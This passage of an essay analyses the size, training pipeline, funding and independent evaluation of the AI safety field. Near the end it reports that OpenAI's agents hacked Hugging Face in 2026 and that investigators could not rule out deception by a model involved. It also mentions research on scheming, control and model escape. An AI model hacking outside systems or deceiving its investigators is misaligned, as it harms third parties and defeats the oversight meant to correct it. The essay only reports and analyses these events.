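Some of his mistakes made the field look too big. He listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. He also counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

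The omissions were probably larger. He included only teams he could identify as working on safety full-time, which gave 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He also missed most university researchers who study the subject without belonging to a safety organisation. One reader noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, which suggested that his earlier counts had missed people. The reader estimated that, if this pattern continued, the real total was one and a half to two times his count.

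The growth rate is too low because McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present number of staff in every year since its founding. This inflates the early numbers. DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. Someone who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research, while McAleese had about 50. If the field grew from 30 to 600 people in ten years, it grew by 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years.

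There is no full count for 2026, only an estimate for four companies. In March, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated how many people there focus on safety. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, puts the figure at about 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. If her 373 replaces the 85 that McAleese found at three of those companies, his technical total rises from about 600 to about 900.

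Most of the difference comes from OpenAI, where she counts about 200 people and he counts 15. They were almost certainly counting different things. For example, someone who stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice works on safety in the ordinary sense, but may never think about superintelligence.

The field's apparent size depends just as much on what it is compared with. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the FTX Future Fund, compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing other machine learning research. The field's share is much larger by other measures.

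| Measure | Safety | Everything | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers worldwide, 2023 (Aschenbrenner) | 300 | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Staff at four AI companies, 2026 (Parmy Olson) | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, 2025 (*Whose Safety?*) | 1,282 | about 20,000 | 6.4% |

The last row comes from *Whose Safety?* (2026), which found only 34 such papers in 2020. A paper usually has several authors, so these papers must have involved many people who are not on McAleese's list.

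Another count, of safety papers at three big machine learning conferences, supports this. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the growth now comes from researchers whom the field's own donors did not pay, as far as their papers show.

These researchers mostly study the models people use now. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and nearly 600 about attacks on models and defences against them. Only 34 were mainly about scheming or deception, and nine were about control, which here means keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and work on scheming and control often appears on forums instead of at conferences, so the counts for those topics are too low. Still, the number of people working on controlling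 a superintelligence is probably smaller than McAleese's figure, which is in the hundreds.

### Thousands of fellows and few people to supervise them

According to a May 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes admitted fewer than 3% of applicants, yet several did not fill all their places.

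That is a very large intake for a field this size. If technical jobs were still growing by 21% a year from a base of 600, there would be about 126 new ones in 2026, or one for every 16 to 20 fellows. The true number of openings must be higher, because the count misses many employers and because donors were spending much more by then. Some people also do two or three fellowships in a row. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of the fellows could have found a safety job that year.

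The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). It places each fellow with an experienced researcher, who supervises a project for about three months, and some fellows continue for another six months or more. MATS says that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% started organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, came out of the programme. In the count of papers at three conferences, MATS was the main organisation behind 48, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, although DeepMind's staff helped write many more.

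The 80% is weaker evidence of the training's effect than it seems because, as with the earlier camps, many of these people would have entered the field another way. Comparing them with the applicants MATS narrowly rejected would be a much better test. We also can't infer much from the figure about shorter or less famous programmes, which train most of the fellows.

Employers lack people who can work without supervision or supervise others. Because such people are scarce, organisations have nobody to train beginners and hire only those who barely need training. AI makes this worse by taking over the simpler research tasks that beginners used to learn on. The review also found shortages of research managers, security specialists and people to run organisations day to day. Its author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS had published, but employers' statements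 agree with its findings.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider in August 2026 that its biggest constraint was finding enough people who were good enough, according to a Chinese account of the interview (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR had 35 staff and wanted many times more. It could raise the money and was offering up to $503,000 a year.

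At the same time, fellowships were rejecting more than 97% of applicants. Both can be true if most applicants are students and METR needs people who could run an investigation at an AI company within a month. AI companies also want to hire those people.

### Was the shortage predictable?

The shortage closely resembles the one Yudkowsky predicted in 2006 from his ten-year rule. Anyone with ten years of experience in 2026 must have started by 2016. McAleese first estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, then revised his estimate to more than 100. If there were 100, and all of them had stayed and only supervised, each would have had at least 20 fellows to supervise in 2026.

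I don't think this shows that the ten-year rule was right, though. MATS fellows often publish at good conferences within a year or two of starting. Their work may not be outstanding in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is useful, and a professor of machine learning can presumably learn to supervise it in much less than ten years. The shortage supports the weaker claim that some people have to start early so they can teach those who come later. Hanson thought nobody should build a field until shortly before it was needed, but a field that waits that long and then tries to triple in a few years is likely to have too few supervisors.

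Some people would rather look elsewhere for talent than wait for it. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examines whether IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people, could supply engineers for safety work. It includes a trial lasting several days to see what these engineers can do. Hiring them might help with building tests and running experiments, but it seems less likely to provide people who can decide which experiments are worth running.

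Donors now also pay people to change careers. In 2018 Critch advised would-be researchers to live on three years of savings. By 2026 the course provider BlueDot Impact offered career transition grants of up to $200,000 and decided on applications in 12 days on average.

### Who pays

For most of its history, AI safety was limited mainly by money. Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors fund them, runs a database called Trace that lists about $2.8 billion in AI safety grants since 2003, though some of the amounts are rough estimates. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that the main funders will give about two thirds of that total in 2026 alone.

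| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
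| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | $33 million |

The amounts in the table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to one another. Even the larger sum is about a twentieth of the $33.9 billion that, according to Bengio and colleagues, private investors put into generative AI in 2024.

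Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and should supply about 54% of the 2026 total. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor with Cari Tuna, also provides some of the money in the other rows. He is giving $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, nearly as much as Jaan Tallinn, who had funded it alone until then. In 2025, 86% of that fund's $34 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

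Depending so much on one donor has a drawback even if the donor is wise. Coefficient avoids funding some categories of project because they might affect its reputation or its other work, and people with such projects have few other places to seek funding.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2016 the same donor had hesitated over giving MIRI $1.5 million a year.

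Coefficient's commitments that August were more than three times the sudden hundred million dollars that Yudkowsky had warned about in 2006. One of its recent grants, for $10 million, will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation. Yudkowsky's doubts about people who take an interest only once there is money apply less here, because by 2026 the danger had become much easier to see. But a donor that decides in 12 days must rely mostly on its judgment of the person, because it has no time to examine much else.

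Coefficient Giving says staff time is now its main constraint. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants for a living. If together they handle $1.85 billion a year, each is responsible for $31–62 million on average. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient staff member, explains that filling gaps nobody has applied to fill takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* (2026) hands part of that work to outsiders by inviting them to found new organisations, with funding that can exceed $200 million for the largest.

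Governments support the field more by employing people than by giving grants. McAleese lists 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, more than he found at any AI company, and another 25 in governance. The European AI Office has 50, and its American counterpart has 10. Government grants are small compared with Coefficient's. The UK institute offered up to £4 million for projects that help society withstand harm from AI, and it runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. That fund relies partly on companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

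### Fortunes that depend on AI

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A rough estimate on an effective altruism forum is that Anthropic's founders, staff and sympathetic investors have pledged or intend to donate a total of $100–200 billion. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

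Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. The $40 billion also covers giving to every cause. If 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the table together expect to give in 2026.

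The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to turn its pledge into grants. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and has promised $25 billion to causes that include protecting society from AI's dangers. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for that purpose. By November it had not published a list of the grants and had publicly named three people on the team responsible.

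Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The companies' critics can afford more staff when valuations rise, and may have to lay people off when they fall. This has some advantage, since the money arrives when AI is advancing fastest and the work is most urgent. But a three-year research project needs a steady income, and FTX's grantees lost funding when the company collapsed in 2022.

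I worry more about a conflict of interest than about the ups and downs. If a campaign for a halt succeeded, AI shares would probably collapse, along with the fortunes that were meant to pay for safety research. Donors who hold such shares therefore have a financial reason to prefer research over a halt, whether or not they ever act on it. Four of the funders in the table have a link to Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021. The company's announcement named Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. Schmidt is behind Schmidt Sciences, and the Center is now Macroscopic.

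Tallinn's record suggests that donors can resist the incentive, though others may not. His stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of his Anthropic investment.

Two funders have made rules about their financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. A rule as strict as Astralis's is expensive, because those employees are likely to be the field's largest new group of donors.

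### The terms on which companies admit outsiders

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs the company's permission to examine its systems. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated with help from Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. Coefficient pays for much of Redwood's work. *METR DFIR Role*, a scathing blog post by Ottenheimer (2026), lists the conditions of the investigation. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled, and used about $400,000 of credits donated by OpenAI. On the first two visits it saw 285 transcripts OpenAI had picked, and it got the full set only on the third. OpenAI could redact the report and commented on its tone and emphasis. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

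METR also analysed the evidence with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and admitted that it could not have ruled out being deceived by the model. Ottenheimer goes too far in treating all this as proof that the investigation was worthless. He knows about the conditions because METR published them, and without its report the public would have had only OpenAI's account. But METR was in a weak position, because it depended on the company it was investigating for the evidence, the office and the model it used for analysis.

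The arrangements that followed in the autumn were better. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff roughly the access an employee has. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and are allowed to publish less.

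OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which admitted four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners makes both companies seem more tightly supervised than they are. A bank cannot choose its examiners, and their regulator can punish it, while METR can only publish. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Delaying a report can do similar damage if the company releases the model in the meantime.

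Tallinn is trying to get the leading AI companies to inspect each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting these inspections, which would be independently supervised and aimed at dangers such as a model escaping from a test. Competitors would know where to look, and they would not need the inspected company's goodwill to stay in business. But they might also learn its secrets, which is a good reason for a company to refuse.

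For now, a few small organisations do most of this work. The six people METR has at Anthropic are about a sixth of the staff it had in August, and it has to find others for OpenAI. If Google and Meta offered the same access, METR might not have anyone to send.
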